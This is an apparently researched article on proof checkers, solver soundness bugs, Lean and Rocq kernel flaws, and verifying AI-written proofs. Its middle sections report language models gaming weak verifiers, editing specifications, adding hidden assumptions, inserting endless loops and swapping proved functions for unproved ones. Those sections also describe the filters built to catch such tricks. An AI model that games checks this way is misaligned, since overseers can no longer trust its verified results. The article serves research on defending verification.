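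Even a certified query could be wrong if Verus generated it incorrectly. Verus translates Rust through two intermediate languages, the second called AIR, and then generates the solver's formula. A validator exported from Isabelle checks this last step by recomputing the formula from the AIR program and comparing it with what Verus sent to Z3. All 3,726 queries passed, and the checkers certified exactly the text that the validator had approved. Parthasarathy and colleagues check the translation from Viper to Boogie in a similar way.

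The validator needed several rounds of repair. Its definition of what AIR programs mean failed four of six reviews, although the validator had reported full success each time. In the fourth, a reviewing agent built a false query that the system validated and certified. Two of the system's parsers split a specially written symbol in different ways, so they read different formulas from the same text. The agents fixed this, then compared the parsers on two million generated and altered inputs and found no other disagreement.

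### Wrong answers from checkers and solvers

The project also compared existing tools with the verified checkers and other independent references. Philipp reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers.

The defect in lrat-check, a program distributed with DRAT-trim, is the easiest to follow. The formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂)

is true whenever x₂ is true. The program nevertheless accepts a one-line "proof" that adds the empty clause with no hints at all. It never confirms that the hints lead to a contradiction, which is the one thing an LRAT checker has to do. Someone had already reported this defect and proposed a fix. Another checker, lrat-trim 0.2.0, accepts a false proof that uses a clause of the form x ∨ ¬x as if it left only one possibility.

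The proof checker DRAT-trim misreads numbers with leading zeros. It treats them as base 8, a convention in some programming languages, so it reads `-010` as −8 instead of −10. If a formula requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, with the second condition written as `-010`, DRAT-trim reads it as requiring x₈ to be both true and false and wrongly confirms that it is unsatisfiable.

Z3 gave a wrong "unsat" in its theory of finite sets. The formula requires a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets every condition. Z3 made this error with its default settings, even in a build that included recent fixes to the same theory. It also made mistakes with whole-number division under non-default settings.

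Clasp finds solutions to sets of logical rules. Philipp gives a small program that has two solutions but for which clasp reported none, and another for which it reported the wrong optimum. Boolector and Bitwuzla, which reason about machine numbers, mixed up local names that shared a scope.

None of the solver defects affects the certified Verus queries. For example, Verus never uses Z3's finite sets. The findings show that mature tools can give false proofs, but they include no verified program that is wrong. Philipp reported the defects in DRAT-trim, lrat-trim, Sundance, Z3 and clasp on 18 November 2026. Three days later, clasp's maintainers had fixed both of its defects, and Z3's maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. Sundance's developers planned a fix, and DRAT-trim's maintainers had not replied.

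### What an accepted certificate guarantees

For the verified LRAT checker, the guarantee is a single implication. If b is the content of the input file, then

accepted ⟹ there is a formula f such that parse(b) = f and f is unsatisfiable

An accepted certificate proves something about the formula as the checker's parser reads it. If the parser misread a minus sign or a number, the proof would be correct but about the wrong formula, so Philipp's project also verified the LRAT checker's parser against a written grammar.

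If the solver supplies the formula, its certificate can be valid even though its answer to the original query is wrong. For example, if a script asserts x = 1, withdraws it and then asserts x = 2, Sundance ignores the withdrawal and returns "unsat", although the remaining assertions are satisfiable. Its certificate is a valid refutation of x = 1 ∧ x = 2, and even the verified LRAT checker accepts it. The new SMT checkers avoid this by reading the original query and requiring every assumption in the refutation to be an assertion still in force.

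A rejected certificate proves nothing about the formula, because the solver may have reached the right answer but recorded a step incorrectly, or the checker may not support the theory the formula uses. The new checkers, for example, reject every query about strings.

Certificates remove Z3 from the trusted base for the certified queries, but much else must still be trusted. Philipp, whose project lists its remaining assumptions in trust manifests, names the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the parsers, the code that prints the verdict, and the specifications. Verus's translation from Rust to AIR and its standard library must also be trusted. A separate run certified 95.9% of the library's proof obligations, but 87 still depend on Z3 alone.

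The translation from Rust is a weakness. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus that the project used, two involving recursive types and one involving bit shifts. Each lets Verus accept a false postcondition in an ordinary crate that uses no bypass. The certificates cannot reveal these bugs, because the query that Verus generates is unsatisfiable and Z3 answers it correctly.

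## Proof search by language models

Checking certificates removes the need to trust the solver, and checking proofs does the same for a language model that searches for them. The model generates a proof, and a sound checker accepts or rejects it. In a different design, a model reads the code and a property and outputs a yes-or-no verdict on whether the property holds. That verdict comes without a guarantee because no checker verifies it.

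### A checker's verdict and a model's opinion

Write check(c, π) for the checker's answer to a claim c and a proposed proof π. The checker is sound if

∀c ∀π. check(c, π) = accept → c is true

The formula applies to every text π, regardless of who or what wrote it. A model whose first 999 attempts fail wastes computing time, but if the checker accepts the thousandth, that proof gives the same guarantee as an expert's. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved a theorem of the same form about their LRAT checker.

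In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) justify brute-force search by reasoning that Verus accepts no incorrect proofs, so one can keep sampling until a correct one turns up. They had models write Rust programs together with specifications and Verus proofs. The models produced 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million remained after duplicates were removed. Of those, 6.9 million passed a recent release of Verus. The claim that Verus accepts no incorrect proofs is slightly too strong, since Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in one version.

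The argument also requires that the checker receive the original claim. If the model can change it or add assumptions before it reaches the checker, the checker may correctly accept a different claim from the one that needed proving.

No comparable theorem exists for a language model's answers. A model can answer "yes" for a false property, and that answer leaves no record that a simple program could check. Researchers can measure a model's error rate on a test set, but that rate may not hold for harder properties, or for arguments that another model has learned to make convincing.

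A language model's claim that a property is false can be wrong. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated descriptions of distributed systems into Verus, then had one model session write proofs and a second review them. One task was to prove that a group of servers never has two leaders in the same election term. The first session declined, claiming that the property was false, and gave a ten-step run in which a three-server cluster ended up with two leaders. The second session retraced the run and found that the protocol description did not permit its first step. The first session then wrote a proof, which Verus accepted.

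The property was true because a mistake in the protocol description prevented any server in a cluster of two or more from ever becoming a candidate, so there were never two leaders. Before the proof existed, a reader would have had two conflicting opinions about the property, each with a plausible argument.

A model judge is safer when a proof must also pass a sound checker. The judge may then mistakenly reject a valid proof, but it cannot let a false claim through. Strelbytska and colleagues use their reviewer this way when it examines proofs. They have no such protection when a model declares a property unprovable, as one of their translation pipelines did for 2,851 of 16,459 properties. They acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell false statements from true ones that are too hard to prove.

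### What a pass rate leaves open

Neither design is complete, because the model may never propose a proof that exists, and some true claims have no proof in the checker's logic. A model judge can always return an answer, but it may label a true property false, as the prover did with the election property.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole code repositories. It uses 43 Lean projects based on real software, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from projects in Dafny, Verus or Coq. Each project fixes the data types, function signatures and specifications, with 2,705 specifications across all projects. In code-and-proof mode, the agent writes the functions and proves that they meet every specification. In proof-only mode, it receives reference implementations and writes only the proofs. Agents can use Lean throughout and have 90 minutes per project. They can submit a formal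 proof that a specification is faulty.

A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. The table shows how many of the 43 each agent solved.

| Agent | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

In code-and-proof mode, the best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects (63%). It finished 25 of those 27 within 45 minutes, so more time alone would probably not have helped it finish many more. The time limit mattered more for Claude Opus 4.8, which was still writing proofs when its runs ended.

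The agents tended to fail on the same specifications. On a smart contract called `piggybank`, all four agents proved the same 17 specifications in both modes and failed to prove the same six. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, while the six concern every state the system can reach through a sequence of calls. Proving those six requires induction and an invariant that the agents never found. Further attempts of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

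In five cases, agents legitimately made the task easier by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements met the same specifications, which did not rule out slower code. The agents proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 for the reference implementations.

A complete system can prove every true statement, so one true statement that it never proves refutes completeness, and no finite number of successes can establish it. The choice of tasks also affects the score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, which Ye and colleagues did not test, each solved all 40 tasks in the evaluation by Strelbytska and colleagues, but the team had chosen those tasks from ones its own pipeline could already prove. The pipeline proved 3,094 (60%) of 5,160 properties that a conventional program had translated. The rest are an unknown mixture of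 false statements and hard ones.

The number of attempts can matter even more, so a solve rate means little without it. Di and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their synthetic programs and tested it on 150 short Verus tasks. It solved 18% of them with one attempt per task and 75% with 100 attempts.

### Many attempts and a small error rate

Real checkers have occasional bugs, so their soundness is not perfect. Suppose that an agent writes a program with a proof, submits both, and tries again until the tool accepts. On each independent attempt, the tool wrongly accepts with probability e and rightly accepts with probability p. The chance that the first acceptance comes on attempt k and is wrong is (1 − e − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · e. Adding this up over all k gives

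P(first acceptance is wrong) = e / (e + p)

The table uses an illustrative error rate of e = 10⁻⁷, or one wrong acceptance in ten million attempts.

| Chance of a right acceptance, p | First acceptance is wrong | Average attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 1% | 99,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 91% | 9.1 million |
| 0 (the claim is false) | 100% | 10 million |

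With the same prover, acceptance is excellent evidence that a proof is correct when the agent often succeeds, and poor evidence when it almost never does. If the program is fixed in advance and a correct proof exists, accepting an invalid proof does less damage because the claim is true anyway. If the agent also writes the program, the accepted program may be wrong.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk of accepting a false claim. If each attempt has a chance e of being wrongly accepted, the chance of a wrong acceptance in N attempts is at most N · e. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) mentions that the mathematical system Goedel-Prover tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. At e = 10⁻⁷, that many attempts at a false claim would produce a wrong acceptance about 0.26% of the time.

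The analysis above treats e as a fixed property of the tool, which is reasonable only if nobody is searching for the tool's errors. Only particular inputs trigger a bug, so e is the share of an author's attempts that trigger it, and it depends on the author. For a person writing ordinary proofs, that share may be tiny. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof makes it produce more proofs like the accepted ones, including any that were accepted through a bug or a bypass. The attempts also stop being independent when a model reads the tool's error messages and adjusts its next attempt.

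Training a model can greatly increase the number of false claims a tool accepts, even if the tool itself does not change. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts to prove each of 1,000 false claims, and e is the probability that the tool accepts any one attempt. If e is 10⁻⁷, the expected number of false claims accepted is 0.1. If training raises e to 10⁻⁴, the expected number is about 95.

### Training against an imperfect verifier

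In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the scoring program has a gap. Their tasks describe eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weak verifier only checks whether the answer gives the right direction for the trains in the task, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The strict verifier renames the trains before checking the answer, so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

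The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. Under the weak verifier, the weak and strict scores rose together for about 250 steps and then separated. After 500 steps, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. Under the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, although it comes from one pair of runs with a small model.

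Some released models took the same shortcut. Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took it 4 times and the smaller GPT-5 nano more than a third of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5 mini's count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high, so some of the extra computation went into finding ways around the task. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two open Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning took no shortcuts, so it does not always lead to them.

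*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of training language models against weakened verifiers. The models explained why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered, such as the user's role. Because only 124,416 requests are possible, a program can compute the correct reasons for every decision and score the explanations exactly. One of the weakened verifiers checked only that the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. After training against it, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.940 on that verifier, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation it named eight features when three determined the decision. Training against the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

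One imperfect verifier, a language model acting as judge, caused no damage in this experiment, which is mild evidence against assuming that all model judges fail under training. A verifier that checked only the words "allow" or "block" was so easy to satisfy that the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. In all ten replication runs, the model did worse with the verifier that ignored extra features than with exact scoring. The difference was statistically significant in seven runs, but the size of the damage varied too much for Arunkumar and colleagues to give a general figure.

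Neither study involved proofs about programs, but Tan found a related problem in Dafny. Training on an initial set of tasks raised the share of verified answers from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain was suspect, because the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Even a perfectly sound verifier would not have prevented this. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the verified share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results are not directly comparable because they come from different task sets.

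### Bypasses in AI-written proofs

In Verus and Lean, the claim and its proof often share a file. A model with permission to write the proof may therefore be able to change the claim. The full claim was

A ⊢ ∀x. P(x) → Q(x, f(x))

and researchers have seen models or agents interfere with every part of it.

A language model can get a proof accepted by adding assumptions. Di and colleagues found proofs that assumed the postcondition they were supposed to establish. A model can also mark a function as trusted, which makes Verus accept the function's postcondition without checking its body. In both cases, the prover still reports success.

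**Edited specifications**, which change P or Q, were the most common form of cheating in the same project. In one example, the model turned a function's postconditions into preconditions. The function then guaranteed nothing, and its callers had to prove those conditions instead.

Some models put an endless loop before the end of a function. That function never returns, which makes it partially correct for any specification. Verus now requires a termination argument for every loop.

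A misleading definition leaves the text of P and Q unchanged but gives its symbols meanings a reader doesn't expect. Ye and colleagues describe definitions that make every number "less than or equal to" every other, so any specification that consists only of such an inequality is trivially true. Such a definition adds no axiom, and the resulting proof can pass Lean's check.

An agent can prove that one function meets the specification and supply a different one to run. While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues received a submission for a shortest-path library in which the proved function was defined as whatever answer the specification called for. No computer could run that definition, so the submission included an ordinary algorithm to run in its place. The proof did not cover that algorithm. Testing would not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm gave the same results as the reference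 on 20,440 generated graphs. Stronger specifications would not have helped either, because the proved function would have met them by definition.

In the Verus project, smaller models were particularly prone to cheating. Di and colleagues warn that without a filter the model tends to cheat "more and more", because accepted cheats become training data for the next version.

### Filters and their gaps

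The most basic protection is to prevent the model from changing the claim it must prove. Vero's grader takes only the text between marked points in the agent's files and inserts it into a fresh copy of the project, which discards all other changes, including edits to specifications and supplied definitions. Strelbytska and colleagues use a tool called lynette, which compares the original file with the submission and rejects changes to contracts, executable code or the definitions that specifications use. To let the model prove lemmas in any way, lynette ignores the contents of proofs, so it misses any assumption hidden there.

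A syntax check can look for those assumptions. The version that Strelbytska and colleagues added to lynette rejects any bypass that was not already in the task. A plain text search is too weak, because a bypass can appear under another name or come from a macro, a piece of code that generates other code. Even a careful check covers only the bypasses on its list, and the endless loops contained no suspicious keyword for it to find.

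As a stronger check, Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems, once a project builds. This list comes from the finished proof, so disguising the source text doesn't hide an axiom. Vero accepts three standard axioms of Lean's logic, plus any that its curators approved for a particular project.

This allowlist rejected 368 results, mostly because they used a standard Lean command that evaluates a claim with the compiler instead of having the kernel check a proof, so the count doesn't measure attempts at deception. A claim evaluated this way may well be true, but accepting it means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. On a library for the Base58 text encoding, GPT-5.5 lost 28 of 53 specifications this way, and the example that Ye and colleagues print is true. The allowlist therefore makes the system less complete but keeps the trusted base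 smaller.

Misleading definitions can pass the allowlist, so Vero screens definitions that agents add for standard notions such as "less than". A rule looks for definitions that ignore their inputs or override the standard library's version. If a definition does both, the grader rejects it automatically. If it does only one, a language model reviews the surrounding code to decide whether the definition is legitimate. A misleading definition can still get through if it does neither, because the model never reviews it, or if the model makes a mistake. The grader also rejects the language feature that makes the switched function possible, and an agent that uses it gets no credit for the entire run.

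Filters are useless if the model can turn them off or edit their results. Strelbytska and colleagues run the prover, the reviewer and the checking scripts under separate user accounts. Only the scripts' account can add a proof to the main version of a project, and it signs a record of every check. The prover can read these records but not change them.

A filter that bans every assumption may be too strict for real projects, which often need a few while work continues. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes using Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each element points to both its neighbours. The final result was "45 verified, 0 errors", but the paper reports that 11 of the original 75 assumptions remained. All 11 concern the connection between the chain of pointers and the abstract sequence it represents. Verus does not count assumptions as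 errors, so the error count alone would not have revealed them.

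## Proof assistants and the small programs that check proofs

Even if a filter catches every edited specification and hidden assumption, the verdict still depends on the kernel, the program in a proof assistant that checks proofs. In 2026, people working with language models got both Lean and Rocq to accept false statements.

### How a tactic script becomes a proof

In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression that has this type. Such an expression is called a proof term. Checking a proof therefore works like checking the types in a program. Take the statement "if p and q, then q and p", which a Lean user can prove with two commands:

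```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The commands are tactics, small programs that each build part of a proof term. Here they produce

`fun h => And.intro h.right h.left`

The kernel receives the statement and this term, and works out what the term proves:

1. `fun h` introduces h as an assumed proof of p ∧ q.
2. `h.right` takes out the second half, a proof of q, and `h.left` takes out the first half, a proof of p.
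3. `And.intro` combines a proof of q and a proof of p into a proof of q ∧ p.
4. The whole term proves p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which matches the statement.

If the two halves were in the wrong order, the term would prove p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it. The kernel must also check details that are easy to overlook, such as whether `fun h` introduces the h used in the term, and whether a projection, an expression such as `h.right` that takes out one part of a structure, records the correct kind of structure.

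If a tactic has a bug and builds an invalid term, the kernel rejects it, so users can add automation freely.

### Two ways to isolate the kernel

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it outputs proofs that a small independent program can check. Someone who distrusts the system can then write their own checker. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who began the Automath project in the 1960s. In *Lean in Lean*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, lists the criterion among the system's goals.

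The other classic design comes from LCF, a prover of the 1970s. As Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, LCF has an abstract type of theorems, and other code can obtain a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted inference functions. One of these might take the theorems p → q and p and return the theorem q, or return an error if the inputs don't fit. A tactic can call the functions in any order, and any theorem it produces is one that the rules allow.

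Isabelle and the HOL family of provers follow the LCF design. Lean and Rocq use a later formalism, the calculus of inductive constructions. *50 years of proof assistants* describes it as the calculus of constructions with inductive definitions added.

| | Lean and Rocq | Isabelle and HOL |
|---|---|---|
| What the kernel receives | A finished proof term | Calls to inference functions while the search runs |
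| What remains afterwards | The term, which another program can check | Normally only the theorem, though Isabelle can also record proof terms |
| New inductive types | The kernel has built-in rules for them | Code outside the kernel derives them from simpler definitions |
| What protects the kernel from other code | A recheck in a separate process | The type system of the programming language ML |

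An LCF kernel doesn't have to store huge proofs and can be very small. HOL Light's is a few hundred lines long. But an outsider who wants to recheck a theorem normally has to run the original tactics again in the same system. A proof term is a file that anyone can pass to a different checker, which is more useful when the proof's author is an untrusted language model.

### What enlarges a kernel

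Proofs often depend on calculation. To accept that 2 + 2 = 4, Lean's kernel computes both sides and compares the results. By definition, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another number, so 4 is 0 with the successor operation applied four times. Representing 2⁶⁴ this way would take more than 18 quintillion applications. Kernels therefore store numbers in binary and use ordinary fast arithmetic. The user then has to trust that the arithmetic code is correct and that it agrees with the definition.

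Inductive types are a larger addition. When someone declares a type, such as a list or a tree, the kernel generates a recursor, a rule for defining functions and proving statements by going through the type's cases. The kernel has to reject declarations that would lead to a contradiction. Lean's kernel also restricts the recursors of types in Prop, the class of types that are statements, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If a type with two members, `tt` and `ff`, were in Prop, its members would be equal. If its recursor then allowed a function that sends `tt` to "true" and `ff` to "false", that function could be used to prove that true equals false.

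Lean sorts types into numbered levels to avoid paradoxes, and Prop is level 0. To decide whether a type is in Prop, the kernel has to determine whether the type's level is 0. Levels can contain variables, so the kernel has to compare formulas with unknown values.

Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, had a bug in how it compared levels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a false proof that passes only if a checker accepts a comparison that becomes 1 ≤ 0 when its variables are 0. Nanoda accepted it until Bailey fixed the bug.

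Another bug let Nanoda's built-in arithmetic contradict the recursor rules in a file of exported proofs. A checker should generate these rules itself and compare them with the file's, but Nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so it accepted any rule. Someone could therefore give the natural numbers a false rule for "successor". The built-in arithmetic still gave correct results for particular numbers, while the false rule applied to unknown ones. Together, they could be used to prove False, a statement that has no proof in a sound system and from which every other statement follows.

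The third addition is native evaluation, which is much faster than evaluation in the kernel but requires the user to trust much more code. Suppose a user wants to prove that a large number is prime and has a function `isPrime` that can test it. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel evaluate the function according to its definition. `native_decide` instead compiles the function to machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel never repeats the calculation, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler, its runtime system and any hand-written replacements for slow library functions.

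Lean's developers wanted this trust in the compiler to be visible. Wieser, Morrison and Skrivan (2023) discussed online a change that would make native evaluation depend on an explicit axiom about the compiler. Skrivan objected to an axiom that states False outright, since a proof of False normally indicates a bug. Each use of `native_decide` now appears in the list of axioms behind a theorem, which is why Vero's allowlist could reject proofs that use it.

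Rocq also offers fast evaluation, but its kernel contains much of the code for it, including a bytecode machine and built-in machine integers. A proof that uses the bytecode machine adds no axiom, so users can't tell from a list of axioms how much code they are trusting.

### The bugs of 2026

An expert guiding Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq in 2026. They also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. These counts are weak evidence of which system is safest, because a search may go deeper in one system than in another. Finding no proofs of False in the official kernel was also weak evidence that it had no bugs, and Lean's developers fixed several bugs in it that summer.

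The table lists the main faults in Lean. Comparator is the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

| Version with the fix | Fault | What was missing | Did it affect comparator users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | #14484 | A check for undefined variables in opaque definitions | No |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | #14576 | A type check on some arguments in nested inductive types | Yes |
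| 4.33.0, 10 August | #14613 | Recognition of levels that can turn out to be Prop | Yes |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | String slicing | Agreement between a library function and its compiled version | Only if they accept the extra axiom |

Patrick Hulin found bug #14484 with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The kernel already rejected definitions and theorems containing a variable that nothing introduces, like the h in the example without `fun h`. It did not check opaque definitions, whose contents other code cannot look into, for such variables, so a proof could use evidence that nobody had supplied.

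An attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code that Lean runs while it reads a file, and tactics are the most common kind. Lean's developers note that such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways. The new bug therefore made little practical difference to anyone who rechecks proofs in a separate process.

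The next bug was more serious because an exported proof could carry it to another process. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the question for nearly a century.

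Lean accepted the disproof, which used no `sorry` and no added axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported bug #14576. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A nested inductive type contains itself inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. To process it, the kernel creates an auxiliary type, here a special "list of trees", and checks that. The bug involved phantom parameters, which a type declares but does not use in its contents. When the kernel created the auxiliary type, it dropped the argument for a phantom parameter without checking it. An invalid expression in that position could then lead to a proof of False.

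Ordinary users were unlikely to run into this because Lean's front end, which reads source files, does check these arguments. Only a metaprogram that sent a declaration straight to the kernel could avoid that check. Until July, the check was missing from the kernel and existed only in the front end, which nobody is supposed to have to trust.

The developers then reviewed the surrounding code. The release notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve kernel changes (Lean, 2026). Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. The other six add checks or normalization without fixing a known soundness bug. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, closed another gap in the checking of inductive declarations (Lean, 2026).

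De Moura expects more of this. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

### A fault that the kernel could not see

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault outside the kernel. The security firm's researchers found it while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. When a Lean program reads one byte at an enormous position in a string, the logical definition gives the empty string because the string ends long before that point, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

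The researchers proved that the result was empty by computing it with the ordinary evaluator, and proved that it wasn't by computing it with `native_decide`. From this contradiction they "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel applied valid rules correctly, but to a false axiom. Listing the axioms would have shown the three standard ones and a fourth from `native_decide`.

Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself five days after the report. The mismatch affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It did not affect proofs that avoid native evaluation, which is a good reason to avoid native evaluation when a slower check is feasible.

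### When a second checker helps

The Collatz "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which shares no code with the official kernel. That version checked the argument that the official kernel ignored, but it didn't verify the type name in a projection. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated flaw, and Bailey had fixed it a week before the report about Lean's kernel.

Two checkers can give far more protection than one. If each wrongly accepts one attempt in ten million and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both wrongly accept a given attempt is only 10⁻¹⁴. In general the chance is

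P(both wrongly accept) = e₁ · c

where e₁ is the error rate of the first checker and c is the chance that the second accepts an attempt that has already fooled the first. A second checker multiplies the protection only if c is small.

Shared code is one thing that makes c large. Lean4lean also had bug #14576, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda is an experimental variant of nanoda, so it is likewise a poor independent check on nanoda's results.

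A deliberate attack is harder to stop. Every false proof contains at least one invalid step, so if both checkers examine the whole proof, the attacker needs a step that both wrongly accept. The official kernel accepted any expression as the argument for a phantom parameter, and Nanoda accepted projections with the wrong type name wherever they occurred. An attacker could exploit both bugs by using such a projection as the argument for a phantom parameter. Two bugs that affect different forms of expression may not overlap, in which case no single invalid step would pass both checkers.

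Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. Either way, attackers can learn what to look for from a public bug report, and users of an old version remain exposed until they update.

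De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and the current nanoda did not have the second. In the release notes for version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) therefore urges anyone who may face malicious proofs to update both checkers. De Moura's conclusion is reasonable but depends on how quickly developers find bugs. The nanoda bug had been fixed for only a week, and before that, up-to-date versions of both checkers would have accepted the proof.

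A user who requires several checkers to agree also rejects some correct proofs. If one checker has a gap or a performance problem, it rejects proofs that the others rightly accept.

### What the Kernel Arena tests

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site for testing these checkers. It had five checkers when Breitner (2026) described it in February, and he considered three of them serious and complete: the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda. The site has since added others. Lean's developers hope that disagreements between kernels will expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

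Lean Kernel Arena's tests for proof checkers include invalid proofs that a checker should reject and valid ones that it should accept. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. Accepting invalid proofs comes first because it is the more harmful error.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* reports that version 4.35.0 of the official Lean kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Lean4lean also rejected all the invalid proofs but did not accept seven valid ones. It took about 40 minutes to check the mathematical library Mathlib, compared with 34 for the official kernel, so a second check of a large project is practical.

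A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the tests come from bugs that developers have already fixed. *Lean4Lean* (2024) states that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error condition. Developers can't write tests for such conditions in advance. Models can help by trying unusual cases. Anthony Wang used Aristotle, Harmonic's proving model, to find one of the suite's false proofs, which exploits the recursor restriction for Prop.

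A checker can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In one run, sonanoda rejected Wang's false proof because the file lacked a field that its parser expected. It stopped before checking any logic, so the result doesn't show whether sonanoda has the bug.

Some tests have no expected answer. On one about nested types, lean4lean accepts the file, while Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, rejects it. On another, about projections, kiota accepts the file and lean4lean rejects it. These disagreements are useful to developers, but without an authoritative written definition of Lean's logic, no one can say which kernel has the bug.

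### Moving features out of the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He asks in the title why a kernel should contain so much.

Isabelle/HOL instead handles user-declared tree types outside its kernel. Code there builds each type from simpler ones and proves its induction rule as a theorem. If this code omits a condition, the proof normally fails and the user sees an error. Lean's kernel accepted a false theorem because of the same omission.

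Lean's bug list supports Paulson's argument. At least four of the twelve kernel changes in version 4.33.0 concern inductive types, as does the fix in 4.33.1. But Lean cannot simply adopt the HOL design, because its logic relies on the kernel to compute with inductive types and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean. A smaller step would be to translate each finished declaration into simpler forms and check the result with a kernel for a simpler logic. Breitner has started on this for inductive types in the project lean-inductive-models.

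### Kernels with a correctness proof

A verified kernel would give a stronger guarantee than tests can. Mario Carneiro, who leads the work on lean4lean, explained what it would take in a discussion archived under Carneiro, Song and colleagues (2023). It needs two theorems:

1. Everything that the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory, as a mathematician would write it down.
2. That type theory has a model in standard set theory with some extra assumptions, so False is not one of its theorems.

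The second theorem has to use assumptions from outside Lean, because of Gödel's result about consistency proofs. But Carneiro was more worried about the first, since a large program leaves "a lot of room for trivial errors". The events of 2026 support his concern. De Moura describes #14576 as an implementation bug that reveals no hole in the theory.

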